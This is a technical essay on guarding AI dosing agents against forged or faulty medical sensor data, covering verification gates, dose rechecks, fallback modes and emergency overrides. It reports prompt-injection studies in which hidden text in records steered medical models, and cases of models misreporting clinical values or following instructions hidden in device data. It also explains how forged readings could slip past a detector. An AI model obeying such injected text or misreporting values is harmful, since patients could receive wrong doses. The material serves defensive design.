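Shin and colleagues concluded in 2016 that there was no robust, general defence against spoofing active sensors. PyCRA also cannot protect ECG electrodes or thermometers, because they emit no signal to switch off. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen go further in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019), writing that the conversion of a physical quantity into an analogue signal "fundamentally cannot be authenticated".

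A different way to challenge a sensor is through the treatment. In *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016), the equipment that acts on a system adds small, secret variations to its actions and looks for their effects in the sensor readings. An insulin pump could in theory vary its background dose slightly and check whether the reported glucose responds. But insulin acts slowly, and meals would probably hide the effect of any variation small enough to be safe.

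### Detectors trained on simulated attacks

A designer can train a model to recognise false data instead of writing rules. DSTAN-Med is a neural network that checks six signals at once for values that do not fit together and for changes over time that look wrong. None of the signals is glucose. Hasan and colleagues used 3,643 records of intensive care patients' vital signs, 22,317 records of intensive care waveforms, and data from 15 healthy volunteers with wearable sensors.

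The researchers knew of no public medical dataset that contains real attacks, so they inserted simulated ones. The simulated attacker could send a single false value, freeze a signal, or add a growing or constant error, but could alter only one signal at a time. The results below are for the mildest attacks, in which a constant error, for example, was between half and one standard deviation of the signal. TranAD was the best of the four existing detectors in the comparison.

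| Data | Attacks detected by DSTAN-Med | Attacks detected by TranAD | DSTAN-Med alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care vital signs | 73.3% | 65.6% | 87.6% |
| Intensive care waveforms | 72.5% | 64.2% | 86.8% |
| Wearable sensors | 68.2% | 60.8% | 84.4% |

DSTAN-Med consistently beats the older detector but still misses more than a quarter of these attacks. It also examines only 15 successive values at a time, which is 0.6 seconds for the waveforms and wearables at 25 values a second. The "gradual drift" in those tests lasted less than a second, so the results give almost no evidence about whether it would detect an error that builds up over an hour.

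Hasan and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate, and we can't calculate one from the share of correct alarms without knowing how common the attacks were. For the vital signs, if 5% of the tested windows contained an attack, the figures imply that about 0.5% of clean windows set off an alarm. If half the tested windows contained an attack, the rate would be about 10%. The 10% figure is probably closer, because the procedure had a 5% chance of starting an attack at each step, so more than half of all 15-step windows should contain one.

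The attacker in these tests knew the normal range of each signal but not how the detector worked. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an attacker who knew the detector, or one who altered several signals together. An attacker who knew the detector could target DSTAN-Med's final step. That step cancels an alarm if every value is within fixed range and rate limits, on the assumption that such a reading is probably genuine. Anyone who keeps forged values within those limits could therefore prevent an alarm. The researchers argue that an outsider could not do this and still mislead clinicians. They also report that the step loses almost no real detections, which is surprising because a small constant error would normally stay within the limits.

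### How many alarms a ward would get

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many alarms when software checks every reading. Suppose 100 patients wear sensors that report once a minute, or 1,440 times a day, and a check wrongly flags 0.5% of good readings:

100 × 1,440 × 0.005 = 720 false alarms a day

The ward would get 720 false alarms a day, or one every two minutes. If an attacker forged one patient's readings for an hour and the check caught 73% of them, there would be about 44 real alarms, and 94% of the day's alarms would still be false. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the ward would get 14,400 false alarms a day.

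Errors in successive readings are not independent, because a patient who sleeps on the sensor can push its readings down for as long as they lie there. Requiring three flagged readings in a row therefore prevents fewer false alarms than it would if errors were independent. In that case, the chance of three together would be 0.005³, and the ward would get one false alarm about every eight weeks. Waiting for three readings also delays the alarm and misses a single forged value.

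A better approach for an AI agent is to run the strictest check only when a reading is about to change a dose. With six dose decisions per patient per day, the same 0.5% rate gives three false alarms a day across the ward. The software can still record the other flags for later review.

False alarms can hurt patients by stopping treatment. Newsroom America's *FDA: Tandem Diabetes Recalls Tandem Mobi Insulin Pumps* (2026) describes pumps that wrongly detected a blockage and suspended insulin until the user responded. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October 2026. The fault was in blockage detection, but a plausibility check on glucose readings could cause the same kind of harm if it wrongly cut off insulin.

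### Telling an error from an emergency

A reading may be surprising because the patient is in danger. In the earlier example, the model predicted 90 mg/dL and the sensor reported 55. The sensor may be wrong, or the patient may have received more insulin than the record shows. A heart rate that drops from 80 to zero could mean a loose electrode or a cardiac arrest. Software that discarded every flagged value would hide some of the readings that matter most. It would probably do this most often for the sickest patients, whose condition changes fastest and is hardest to predict.

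A flag should therefore mean that the reading needs confirmation, not that it is false. For glucose, the usual confirming test is a finger-prick, which measures a drop of blood with a separate meter and so does not share the sensor's filament, calibration or radio link. Abbott told users to base treatment on a blood glucose meter when sensor readings did not match their symptoms or expectations. In the case Slovenske novice described, this kind of test revealed the error at once.

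Abbott's advice relies on someone noticing a mismatch, which a sleeping patient cannot do and an agent can do only from other data. Routine fingerstick tests avoid that problem. If they were done every twelve hours, a large constant error or a slow drift could go unnoticed for only about twelve hours. Staff should do them when glucose is steady, or the sensor's normal lag may look like an error. If glucose is falling by 3 mg/dL a minute and the lag is ten minutes, an accurate sensor will read 30 mg/dL higher than the meter. Sugar on the patient's finger can also make the meter read too high, so a surprising result is worth repeating after the patient washes their hands.

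## Verifying readings before the agent sees them or acts

Signature checks and finger-prick tests protect a patient only if the agent cannot skip them. A verification gate, which is ordinary non-AI software, enforces these checks by intercepting every reading before it reaches the agent and every dose the agent proposes before it is delivered.

### Why ordinary software should do the checking

A short program can determine whether a reading's signature is valid, whether the reading is less than ten minutes old, and who was wearing sensor 7F3 at 14:05. These questions have exact answers, and the program gives the same ones every time. A language model would still have to call such a program to check an Ed25519 signature, which takes exact arithmetic on numbers up to 77 digits long. The model could then misreport the result, or text elsewhere in the record could lead it to ignore a failure.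 Telling agents to verify their data did not reliably help in the checklist experiment by Zhan and colleagues.

*VReAct* (2026), a design for language-model agents, distinguishes a gate, which applies fixed program logic, from a judge, which is a call to a model. According to the paper, a gate's main weakness is that it lets through any error its rules do not cover.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested how well language models detect errors in an agent's clinical actions. The study copied correct runs of an agent in a simulated health record and added one error to each copy, such as a wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a changed unit. Six open-weight models judged 416 faulty runs and the correct originals. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged. When they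 saw the whole run, including the record's responses, they flagged faulty runs about 75 percentage points more often than correct ones. They had the most trouble detecting clinical values the agent had misreported, and did worse at this when they also read the agent's reasoning.

Together, the judges and a rule-based checker with access to the full record caught 97% of the errors. This result is encouraging for rule-based checking, but Ghafouri also used a rule-based checker to select the correct runs, so the study provides little evidence about how often such a checker raises false alarms.

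Rules work less well when the content is misleading. Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, gave six agents simulated radiology paperwork, often with a misleading outside document. Agents made a high-severity error in 19.4% of runs with only basic permissions, 16.7% with fixed rules and 13.2% with rules plus a language-model checker. The drop from 19.4% to 16.7% could be due to chance. About two thirds of the blocked actions would have been harmless. The rules could check a document's source, version and patient, but not whether a plausible statement in it was clinically right.

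A hospital can add a model as a second opinion on the content of readings, as long as the model cannot override a failed signature, time or patient check.

### Checking before the agent reads

The gate should run before the agent sees a reading, because a false value is hard to remove afterwards. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with an agent that chose which of 2,009 compounds needed laboratory tests for a heart risk. Faulty graphics chips had corrupted some of the predictions it used without an error message.

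When software corrected the predictions before the agent read them, the agent made the right decision in all 102 requests. When the agent read the faulty values instead, they caused 39 wrong decisions. Replacing the file with a correct one fixed none of these, because the agent's history still contained the old values and the conclusions it had drawn from them. Restoring the agent to its state before it read the faulty values, then supplying correct ones, fixed all 39.

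The experiment involved hardware faults and drug screening, but the same problem could arise in dosing. If a hospital discovers at 14:20 that a 14:05 reading was forged, the software must delete the reading from the chart, discard everything the agent has worked out since 14:05, and cancel any dose the agent has proposed but not yet given.

### The gate, step by step

For the 90 mg/dL reading from bed 12, the gate works in this order:

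| Step | What the gate does |
|---|---|
| Verify | Finds the public key of sensor 7F3, checks the signature on the original 24 bytes, and compares the FHIR Observation with the signed value |
| Check freshness | Confirms that it has not already accepted counter 1,042 and that the reading is less than ten minutes old |
| Check patient | Looks up who was wearing 7F3 at 14:05 |
| Check plausibility | Compares 90 mg/dL with that patient's recent readings and other data |
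| Label | Records the source of the reading and how long the agent may use it |
| Pass on | Gives the agent the value and its labels in fixed fields |

The order matters because each step relies on the ones before it. The gate must verify the signature before it can rely on the time or the device name. It needs both to find the patient, whose history it uses for the plausibility check. If it compared a reading from bed 15 with the history of bed 12, it might reject a good value or accept a bad one.

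The gate should also store nothing from a message that fails a check. If it saved the counter before checking the signature, an attacker could send one forged message with a very high counter value, and the gate would reject the sensor's real readings as old. If rejected values entered the patient's history, an attacker could use them to make a later forgery look normal.

Labels tell the agent's software how much weight a value can bear. *Veritas-RPM* (2026), a design for reducing false alarms in home monitoring, labels each value on arrival as device-verified, patient-reported, taken from the record, or inferred by a language model. Inferred values never reach the agents that decide whether to suppress an alert. "Device-verified" there means a sensor reading with a quality flag, so a hospital that uses signatures needs finer labels, such as these:

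| Label | Example | Possible rule for dosing |
|---|---|---|
| Device-signed | A glucose value signed by sensor 7F3 | Usable |
| Gateway-signed | A blood pressure from a monitor that cannot sign | Usable for small changes, or with a second measurement |
| Typed | A finger-prick result that the patient entered | Usable within limits that a clinician sets |
| Model-inferred | "Ninety", which a model extracted from speech | Not usable until a person confirms it |

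For the 14:05 reading, the agent would receive something like this:

```
{"reading":"7F3-1042","patient":"Patient/12",
"quantity":"glucose in tissue fluid","value":90,"unit":"mg/dL",
"measured":"2026-12-05T14:05:00Z","source":"device-signed",
"usable_until":"2026-12-05T14:15:00Z"}
```

The gate works only if the agent has no other route to the data. An agent that can also query the record directly could pick up an unchecked value from a chart summary. If the gate cannot complete a check, for example because it cannot reach the table of patient links, it should withhold the reading from dosing decisions, and the hospital's fallback plan should determine the next action.

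### Rechecking when the agent proposes a dose

A reading can pass every check and still be out of date when the dose is given. Suppose the patient in bed 12 has a glucose of 190 mg/dL at 15:00, falling by 3 mg/dL a minute. The agent proposes (190 − 110) / 40 = 2 units of insulin, and a nurse approves the dose at 15:20. Glucose is now 130 mg/dL, so the same formula gives 0.5 units.

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studied it in language-model agents and proposed several remedies, including merging the check and the action into one tool so that no time passes between them. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that the combined remedies cut the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8% on a set of 66 tasks. That still leaves most of the flaws, so a dosing system should not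 rely on better prompts or monitoring of the agent's plans. The gate has to repeat its checks immediately before the pump or the ordering system acts:

- Every reading behind the dose is still within its time limit, and no newer one has replaced it.
- The sensor still belongs to the same patient.
- Nobody has revoked the sensor's certificate since the first check.
- The dose follows from the stored values under the clinician's formula.
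- The gate has not already carried out the same proposal.

In the example, the time limit would stop the dose at 15:20. At 15:09 the 190 reading would still be within its limit, but the gate would reject the proposal because the sensor had reported a newer reading, 175, at 15:05. If the sensor reported every minute and the agent took two minutes to respond, that rule would reject every dose. The gate could instead recalculate the dose from the newest verified reading and proceed if the result is nearly the same.

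The recalculation must start from the gate's stored values, because a model can make mistakes when it retypes numbers. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, asked 11 open models to copy lists of 28-digit numbers into a program. With 100 numbers, 44% of runs were perfect in one batch and 39% in another, but no run was perfect with 300. Copying a single glucose value is far easier, and one of the models made no mistakes with 100 numbers. The designer can still remove the risk by having the agent refer to the reading by a name, such as `7F3-1042`, instead of repeating its value.

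The designer must also decide which data may affect the dose. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes PACT, a monitor that checks where each part of a tool call came from. Under PACT's rules, a web page may supply the body of an email but not its recipient. In a dosing call, a nurse's note could likewise contribute to the written explanation but not to the number of units. When PACT combines several values, the result gets the lowest trust level among them. A mealtime dose based on a signed glucose reading and a carbohydrate amount that the patient typed would therefore get the trust level of the typed amount.

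PACT performed perfectly on small test suites when it had correct information about where each value came from. When it had to infer the origins itself, it was right only 77.4% of the time on 20 real tools. A dosing system has only a few tools, so its designers can write the rules by hand, and PACT can use the reading identifiers instead of guessing where values came from.

A value from a trusted source can still be the wrong one for the task. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) tested 50 office tasks in which an agent used such a value, for example a real colleague's address instead of the manager's. Checking only the source let all 50 through. The researchers' system, IntentFlow, blocked all 50 by also comparing each value with what the user had asked for, although the researchers had given it a correct description of each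 request. In a hospital, an agent can similarly use a genuine, signed reading from bed 15 to propose a dose for bed 12. The gate therefore has to compare the patient in the proposal with the patient linked to each reading.

IntentFlow also computes a hash of the approved call and recomputes it just before the tool runs. A dosing gate could use the same method to stop a program from changing 2 units to 20 after approval.

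### A gateway between bedside devices and agents

Bennet Gerlach and Stefan Fischer of the University of Lübeck have built a prototype with several of these features. *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents*, dated September 2026, describes software that collects data from bedside devices over SDC and publishes it to agents through MCP. Agents can read measurements and alarms but cannot change them. They can also propose an action, such as setting a ventilator's oxygen to 45%, through a tool that checks the request but never carries it out.

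Each proposal includes the device, the requested change, the version of the safety rules, an expiry time and a hash of the device data it is based on. When someone approves a proposal, the gateway repeats its checks and rejects the proposal if the data has changed. It also rejects proposals based on data that is marked invalid or older than a set limit, which was 5 seconds in the tests. All 14 simulated sequences of faults and alarms ended as intended. For example, a delayed update did not overwrite a newer one, and a proposal based on version 1 of a device's data failed once version 2 arrived.

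Gerlach and Fischer also tested whether five language models could interpret the published data. Each model ran 28 tasks three times, and together they passed 414 of 420 runs. The six failures came from two tasks. One model wrote that no alarm was active but set the alarm field to "true" in all three runs. Another gave an acceptable answer but reported in a separate field that it had followed an instruction hidden in the data. An ordinary program passed all 28 tasks, so the tasks did not need a language model, and a high score is weak evidence of clinical judgement.

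The time limit may be difficult to apply to real agents. The five models' average response times ranged from 1.2 to 13.6 seconds, and two were above 5 seconds. The researchers tested the limit separately, so no model had to respond within it.

The prototype has not run with a physical device or on a hospital network. Its safety claim assumes that nobody has compromised the host computer or its configuration, and that no program is posing as a medical device. The gateway accepts only device identifiers on an approved list, but an attacker could copy an identifier. The gateway also does not confirm that a device is attached to the right patient. A hospital could build on the prototype's read-only access and its method for tying proposals to data, but would need to add signature and patient checks.

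### Signed statements for a single action

The gate described so far does most of the checking itself. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes dividing the work among independent services, much as a pharmacy relies on a doctor's licence and a patient's record that other organisations maintain. This design, called institutional attestation, works as follows for a prescription:

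1. The agent tells a central hub what it wants to do. The hub replies with a random identifier for this one action and a list of the evidence it needs.
2. The agent asks the patient record, a drug-interaction service and a licence registry for that evidence. Each service checks one condition and signs a statement containing the result, the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The hub verifies the signatures and confirms that every statement carries the right identifier and has not expired, and that no required statement is missing. Any failure ends the request.
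4. The hub applies fixed rules to the signed facts. If they allow the action, it either carries out the action or gives the agent a permit for that action alone. It then adds the decision to a log that reveals later changes.

The agent can collect the statements but cannot forge them, because it does not have the services' private keys. It also cannot reuse yesterday's drug-interaction check, since that statement has a different identifier.

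For bed 12, the verification gate could be one of these services. It would sign a statement that reading 7F3-1042 was 90 mg/dL, belonged to patient 12 and passed its checks. The statement would expire after a few minutes. It should also include the proposed dose. In Salfeld-Nebgen's printed example, the drug-interaction service signs the identifier and the result but no drug name or amount. Unless the hub fixes those details when it issues the identifier, an agent could get approval for 2 units and then submit 20.

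Salfeld-Nebgen supports the design with a proof-of-concept program and two worked examples, one on prescribing and one on releasing software, but reports no measurements of speed, error rates or resistance to attack. Salfeld-Nebgen also acknowledges that the hub can confirm only that a service signed a fact, not that the fact is true. If a service relied on a forged reading, it would sign a false statement, and the hub would accept it.

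Yi and colleagues tested a related mechanism, a separate service that carried out an action only if it matched a current certificate for the same request. In their tests, the service let no wrong action through. It also acted at most once per request. Insulin dosing needs the same limit because a network fault could cause an agent to send the same 2-unit dose twice.

### Instructions hidden in clinical data

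Besides numbers, clinical data contains free text such as device names, comments on results and nurses' notes. A language model receives this text together with its own instructions and may not distinguish between them. An attacker can therefore write text that steers the model, a technique known as prompt injection. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, injections led commercial models to give unsafe advice in 102 of 108 simulated conversations.

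In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) ran 500 attacks on a program that writes medical reports, using five small commercial models. The original design gave one agent all the data and tools. A safer redesign split the work among agents with limited permissions, assembled their prompts on the server and screened incoming text. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Attack | Original design | Redesign |
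|---|---|---|
| Text in the patient's record fields, all aims | 42% | 25% |
| Text in retrieved reference material, all aims | 31% | 10% |
| Either route, aiming to make the agent misuse a tool | 28% | 0% |
| Text in record fields, aiming to change the diagnosis | 76.7% | 73.3% |

The redesign stopped attacks that needed a tool or data the agent no longer had. It barely affected attacks that changed the diagnosis through the record, because writing a diagnosis was the agent's job. Raising an insulin dose is likewise part of a dosing agent's job, so limiting its permissions would not be enough to stop a hidden instruction from raising the dose.

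The screening software rejected only two of the 20 record-field attacks. Two others, written as notes from a physician, succeeded against every model in both designs. Kearns ran each attack once per model and was the only person to score the results, and larger models may resist the attacks better. But these limits don't easily explain such a wide gap between tool misuse and false diagnoses.

Having several agents discuss a case is not a dependable defence. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) found in *The Model Knows Better* that one injected passage changed the decision in up to 61% of cases, partly because every agent read the same passage. When they asked the same models to check the passage separately against the patient's findings, the models rejected it 84% to 89% of the time. A defence based on such checks reduced successful attacks to between 4% and 7% on one set of medical questions. But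 this defence treats test results as findings, so a forged glucose value could count as evidence for the attacker's text. It works best with readings that the gate has already verified.

Text with a valid signature can still be unsafe, because the signature does not show whether a model should obey the text. If someone renames a monitor and the monitor then signs its data, the signature covers the new name, whatever it contains. A note signed through a nurse's login can repeat a false claim from another hospital. Text can also mislead without giving instructions. The false documents in the radiology study contained no instructions, yet 58% of the high-severity errors that agents wrote after receiving them cited the false document as the source.

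The gate should therefore remove free text from readings. It can replace a device's name with its serial number and a comment with a code from a fixed list, such as "sensor warming up". Kearns suggests, but has not tested, a similar separation for results, in which ordinary software writes the values into the report after the model has finished.

Notes are harder to exclude because they may contain something important, such as that the patient is vomiting and cannot eat. One option is to let a note prompt the agent to pause or ask a nurse, but never to raise a dose. Pausing is also risky because an attacker may want to deprive the patient of insulin, so a person should review any pause that a note causes.

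### The forged 270 mg/dL reading at the gate

Suppose malware on the hospital's gateway changes the 14:05 reading from 90 to 270 mg/dL. The verification gate retrieves the public key for sensor 7F3 and checks the signature, which fails because the sensor signed 90. The gate logs the failure and tells the agent that a reading is missing, without revealing the 270. If the agent proposes 4 units anyway, the gate finds no verified reading to support the dose and blocks it.

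An attacker could try to deliver the same false value in other ways.

| How the 270 arrives | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Malware changes only the FHIR Observation | The signed original still contains 90 |
| Malware removes the signature | Sensor 7F3 is on the list of devices that sign |
| Someone resends a real 270 that 7F3 measured last week | The time and counter are old |
| Someone files another patient's real 270 under bed 12 | The sensor that signed it belongs to someone else |
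| An insider also changes the patient link | A rise from 90 to 270 in five minutes fails the plausibility check |
| False firmware signs 270 | The same plausibility check |
| A comment claims that the glucose is 270 | The gate removes the comment; if the agent reads the claim elsewhere, the dose recalculated from 90 is zero |

The gradual forgery described earlier, which reaches 150 mg/dL over an hour, is the exception. If the attacker controls the sensor's firmware, the false readings pass every check. When the agent proposes 1 unit, the gate recalculates the dose from the verified reading of 150, also gets 1 unit and allows the dose. Only a finger-prick or another independent measurement would reveal the error in time.

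## What to do when a reading fails a check

Blocking an insulin dose protects the patient if the glucose reading of 270 mg/dL behind it is forged. But if the reading is real and failed the check because the sensor's certificate had expired, the block withholds 4 units of insulin that the patient needs. A rejected blood pressure reading can be more urgent. If the mean pressure has in fact fallen to 48 mmHg, the patient may need more vasopressor within minutes.

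The designer has to decide in advance how treatment continues after each kind of failure. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), nonbinding guidance on devices that adjust treatment using sensor readings, calls this the fallback mode. It recommends that manufacturers allow for the user's reaction time and make sure the device never obstructs someone who takes over manually.

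### Matching the response to the cause

Many failures have innocent causes. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (Felippe, Dias and colleagues, 2026) describes an early automated system for blood pressure drugs in which monitoring failures interrupted treatment in 7 of 60 patients, mostly because shivering disturbed the measurement. The gate can identify which check failed, and that is often enough to choose a sensible response. The policy below is an example.

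| Failed check | Likely causes | First response | What the agent may do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid signature | Damaged message; a conversion that changed the signed bytes; tampering | Fetch the signed original again, by another route if possible; if that fails, use a second sensor and call security staff | Nothing with this value; the drug's fallback applies |
| Expired certificate | Missed renewal | Renew it and confirm that nobody has revoked it | Make limited dose changes for a set period, if every other check passes |
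| Old time or repeated counter | Radio gap; wrong clock; replay | Send the sensor a random challenge and ask for a new measurement | Wait briefly, then use the fallback |
| Doubtful patient link | Someone moved the device | Ask a nurse to scan the patient and device | Make no changes for either patient who may be involved |
| Implausible value | Sensor fault; real emergency; forgery | Alert a clinician at once and take an independent measurement | Make no changes until someone confirms the value |

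Repeating the measurement helps with only some of these failures. A monitor on the wrong patient, for example, will send the same misleading pressure again.

"Stop" also needs a precise meaning, because the gate can stop the agent from changing doses while the pump continues to deliver the drug. Stopping the drug is a separate decision, and it is dangerous for some drugs. Stopping insulin may be right if the gate detects that forged readings produced the current rate, because continuing that rate would continue the attack.

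### Why holding the current dose can be unsafe

The simplest fallback is to keep the pump running at its current rate. The screen should say something like "continuing at 1 unit an hour" instead of "hold", because hospital staff often use "hold" to mean that nobody should give the dose.

An insulin controller may have set the current rate for only the next few minutes. Suppose a patient needs 1 unit an hour to keep glucose steady, and the controller has raised the rate to 3 units an hour because glucose is 200 mg/dL. If readings then fail for two hours and the pump holds that rate, the patient receives 4 extra units. If each unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, the extra insulin would bring it down to 40 mg/dL. If the controller had instead paused insulin because glucose was falling, holding the rate at zero for hours would let glucose and ketones rise. Returning to the patient's usual background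 rate avoids both problems.

Norepinephrine, by contrast, narrows blood vessels, and doctors infuse it continuously to support blood pressure in patients with shock. *Incidence of hypotension according to the discontinuation order of vasopressors* (Freebairn and Hollander, 2019) cites a half-life of 2 to 6.8 minutes, which would leave only 3% to 36% of the drug ten minutes after the pump stopped. The dosing advice for children in PDR's *Levophed norepinephrine bitartrate* warns against stopping the drug abruptly.

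A single preset rate would not be safe either, because patients need very different amounts. Cour, Bénet and colleagues (2016), in *Predictors of haemodynamic instability during the changeover of norepinephrine infusion pumps*, recorded norepinephrine doses at 764 syringe changes in 118 intensive care patients. The middle half of the doses ranged from 0.2 to 1.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute, so a rate that suits one patient could be less than a fifth of what another needs.

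The same study suggests that these patients tolerate little disturbance. Even though the pumps switched syringes automatically, mean blood pressure changed by more than 25% within half an hour of 15% of the switches. Half of these episodes followed a change in the drug's concentration, but the rate was still about 9% when the concentration stayed the same. Cour and colleagues did not study lost readings, and some of the swings might have happened without a syringe change.

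For norepinephrine, holding the current rate is usually the least harmful fallback for a few minutes. It becomes unsafe as the patient's needs change, because the rate may soon be too low if the patient starts bleeding, and it may be too high if the patient recovers. Someone must come quickly, but Felippe and colleagues report that clinicians typically take more than two minutes to respond to low blood pressure. A change in the infusion then takes another three to five minutes to work.

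Holding the last reading is a different policy and often a worse one. If the last verified pressure was 58 mmHg and the target is 65, an agent that keeps receiving 58 may keep raising the dose without new measurements to support the increases. Felippe and colleagues consider a held value acceptable only for very short gaps.

A second source of data shortens the time without readings. For example, a patient with an arterial pressure line can also wear an ordinary cuff, which the system inflates when the line's readings fail a check. The pump or its controller may fail too. In *Systolic Arterial Pressure Control Using an Automated Closed-Loop System for Vasopressor Infusion*, a study conducted during surgery, the team connected a second norepinephrine pump to each patient and left it set to zero unless the automated system failed.

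### What insulin pumps do without glucose readings

Automated insulin systems routinely lose sensor data, for instance when the patient's body blocks the radio signal, so their makers have already had to choose fallbacks. In July, the US Association of Diabetes Care & Education Specialists (ADCES, 2026) compared five of these fallbacks.

| System | What happens when readings stop | How long the fallback lasts |
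|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | Delivers a background rate that the algorithm has set, with no automatic corrections | Until a timer expires, unless the user enters a meter reading; the pump then uses its programmed rates |
| Tandem t:slim X2 and Mobi | Switch to the programmed background rate after 20 minutes | Until readings return |
| Omnipod 5 | After 20 minutes, delivers a background rate that the algorithm has set | Until readings return |
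| twiist | Begins its fallback after 15 minutes and reaches the programmed rates within 30 | Until readings return |
| iLet | Asks for meter readings and continues to automate insulin from them | Up to 72 hours; it then delivers no insulin until the sensor reconnects |

None of the first four keeps the latest automatic rate for hours. Tandem Diabetes Care's *Using Personal Profiles with Control-IQ Technology* says Tandem pumps limit the programmed rate to 3 units an hour while the sensor is disconnected. The iLet depends most on its user. It has no manual mode, so ADCES tells users to carry a glucose meter and have another way to take insulin if the sensor is unavailable for more than three days.

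These fallbacks make it fairly safe for a verification gate to discard a suspicious glucose reading. The pump would treat the reading as missing, and one gap in readings taken every five minutes would not trigger the fallback. But a steady stream of believable false readings would not trigger it either. The MiniMed comes closest to addressing this problem, because it can also enter its fallback when it detects that the sensor may be inaccurate or when it has delivered the maximum or minimum amount of insulin for too long.

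### Comparing the harm of using and withholding a reading

Whether the gate should use or withhold a reading depends on how likely the reading is to be false, how much harm a false reading could do, and how long the patient would have to wait. The following numbers are invented to show how these factors interact.

Suppose 1,000 readings at a hospital fail a check. For 950 of them, the only problem is an expired certificate, and one of those comes from an attacker with a stolen key. The other 50 have invalid signatures, and nine of those come from attackers. The remaining 990 readings are accurate. Acting on a forged reading causes 100 points of harm on average.

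Withholding a reading puts the patient on the drug's fallback until someone responds. This costs 0.01 points a minute for insulin and 0.1 for norepinephrine, and it affects attacked patients too, since they also have no usable reading. The expected harm from all 1,000 failures is then:

using every reading = 10 × 100 = 1,000

withholding every reading = 1,000 × harm per minute × delay

The two policies are equal when the delay is 100 minutes for insulin and 10 minutes for norepinephrine. A third policy is to use readings whose only fault is an expired certificate and withhold the rest.

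| Drug and delay until a person responds | Use all | Withhold all | Use only those with expired certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin, 5 minutes | 1,000 | **50** | 103 |
| Insulin, 30 minutes | 1,000 | 300 | **115** |
| Insulin, 4 hours | 1,000 | 2,400 | **220** |
| Norepinephrine, 5 minutes | 1,000 | 500 | **125** |
| Norepinephrine, 30 minutes | 1,000 | 3,000 | **250** |
| Norepinephrine, 4 hours | **1,000** | 24,000 | 1,300 |

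The strictest policy is best for insulin when a nurse is nearby. Sorting the failures is better in most other cases, because it keeps treatment going for the 949 patients with accurate readings but expired certificates and accepts only one of the ten attacks.

In the last row, the calculated harm is lower for dosing from readings with invalid signatures than for waiting. This is a reason not to let an agent control norepinephrine where a patient might wait four hours for help, not a reason to accept the readings. The row also understates the harm of waiting, because the model adds the same harm every minute, while a patient with very low blood pressure can die well before four hours have passed.

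The result also depends on how common attacks are. If there were ten attacks among the expired certificates instead of one, accepting those readings for insulin after a 30-minute delay would lose 1,015 points, and withholding everything would again be better, losing 300. An attacker still needs the device's private key to exploit this policy, but a discarded monitor may contain one. The hospital should therefore keep the grace period short and limit how much the agent can change a dose during it.

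### Should a clinician be able to override the checks?

Most published arguments about emergency override concern implants such as defibrillators, which a doctor may need to reprogram at once. Denning, Fu and Kohno, in *Absence Makes the Heart Grow Fonder*, describe an emergency doctor abroad who needs permission from the physician who prescribed the implant. If the connection to that physician's office is down, the security system may prevent a life-saving operation. Printing the key on a bracelet can also fail, because the patient may lose the bracelet or forget to wear it.

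The argument against an override is that an attacker can use it too. In *Balancing Security and Safety*, James, Schmitt and colleagues review several designs. Some implants grant access to anyone close enough with a magnet or a short-range device, but being nearby is weak evidence that someone is a doctor. Emergency passwords are hard to remember under stress, and more people may learn them over an implant's long life. Even a genuine clinician may choose the wrong setting in a hurry.

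James and colleagues conclude that no design can maximise safety, security and accountability together, and that denying access in an emergency may be more dangerous than risking misuse. The claim about emergencies is plausible, but their review relies partly on studies of other health technology because few studies have tested how people use implants in emergencies. Denning and colleagues proposed a wearable device as a compromise. It blocks unknown implant programming devices until someone removes it, but they tested it only in a software simulation.

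A hospital pump avoids part of this conflict because a nurse can operate it directly. Taking over by hand should require no permission from the gate, and it doesn't make the agent trust any suspicious data. The riskier override is an instruction to let the agent use a reading that failed a check. Hospitals already have a model for this in "break-glass" access to patient records, which Davy Preuveneers describes to Help Net Security as "allow first, audit afterwards". That order suits reading a chart better than dosing, because an audit cannot remove insulin from the body. The override should therefore cover one device, one patient and one failed check, with a limit on the dose:

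```
{"override":"accept reading despite failed check",
"patient":"Patient/12","device":"M4",
"failed_check":"certificate expired",
"approved_by":"nurse 4471",
"reason":"arm cuff shows the same pressure",
"start":"2026-12-05T14:20:00Z","minutes":30,
"largest_dose_change":"10%"}
```

The gate should sign this record and send a copy to another system, so that nobody can delete it unnoticed. It should add to the record each reading and dose that relied on the override, and log failed attempts too, as James and colleagues recommend. The agent must not be able to request or renew an override itself.

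The gate can enforce the 30-minute limit with a timer that counts elapsed time, which still works if someone resets the clock. It should warn staff several minutes before the time runs out, then return to the drug's fallback instead of stopping the infusion. If a nurse has changed the dose by hand, FDA recommends that, before automation resumes, the device prompt for what the patient received. Otherwise, the agent might give insulin on top of a dose it has no record of.

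### Failures that someone causes deliberately

An attacker who can't forge a signature can still make verification fail by changing a single bit. Blocking or delaying messages has a similar effect. If the gate responded to every failed check by stopping the drug, anyone able to disturb the network could deny treatment without stealing a key.

A fallback has to be tolerable even when someone triggers it repeatedly. The insulin pumps in the ADCES comparison mostly meet this test for a few hours because they keep delivering background insulin, although glucose may run high without automatic corrections. A patient on norepinephrine has much less time, so repeated failures should bring someone to the bedside and start a measurement that does not use the same network.

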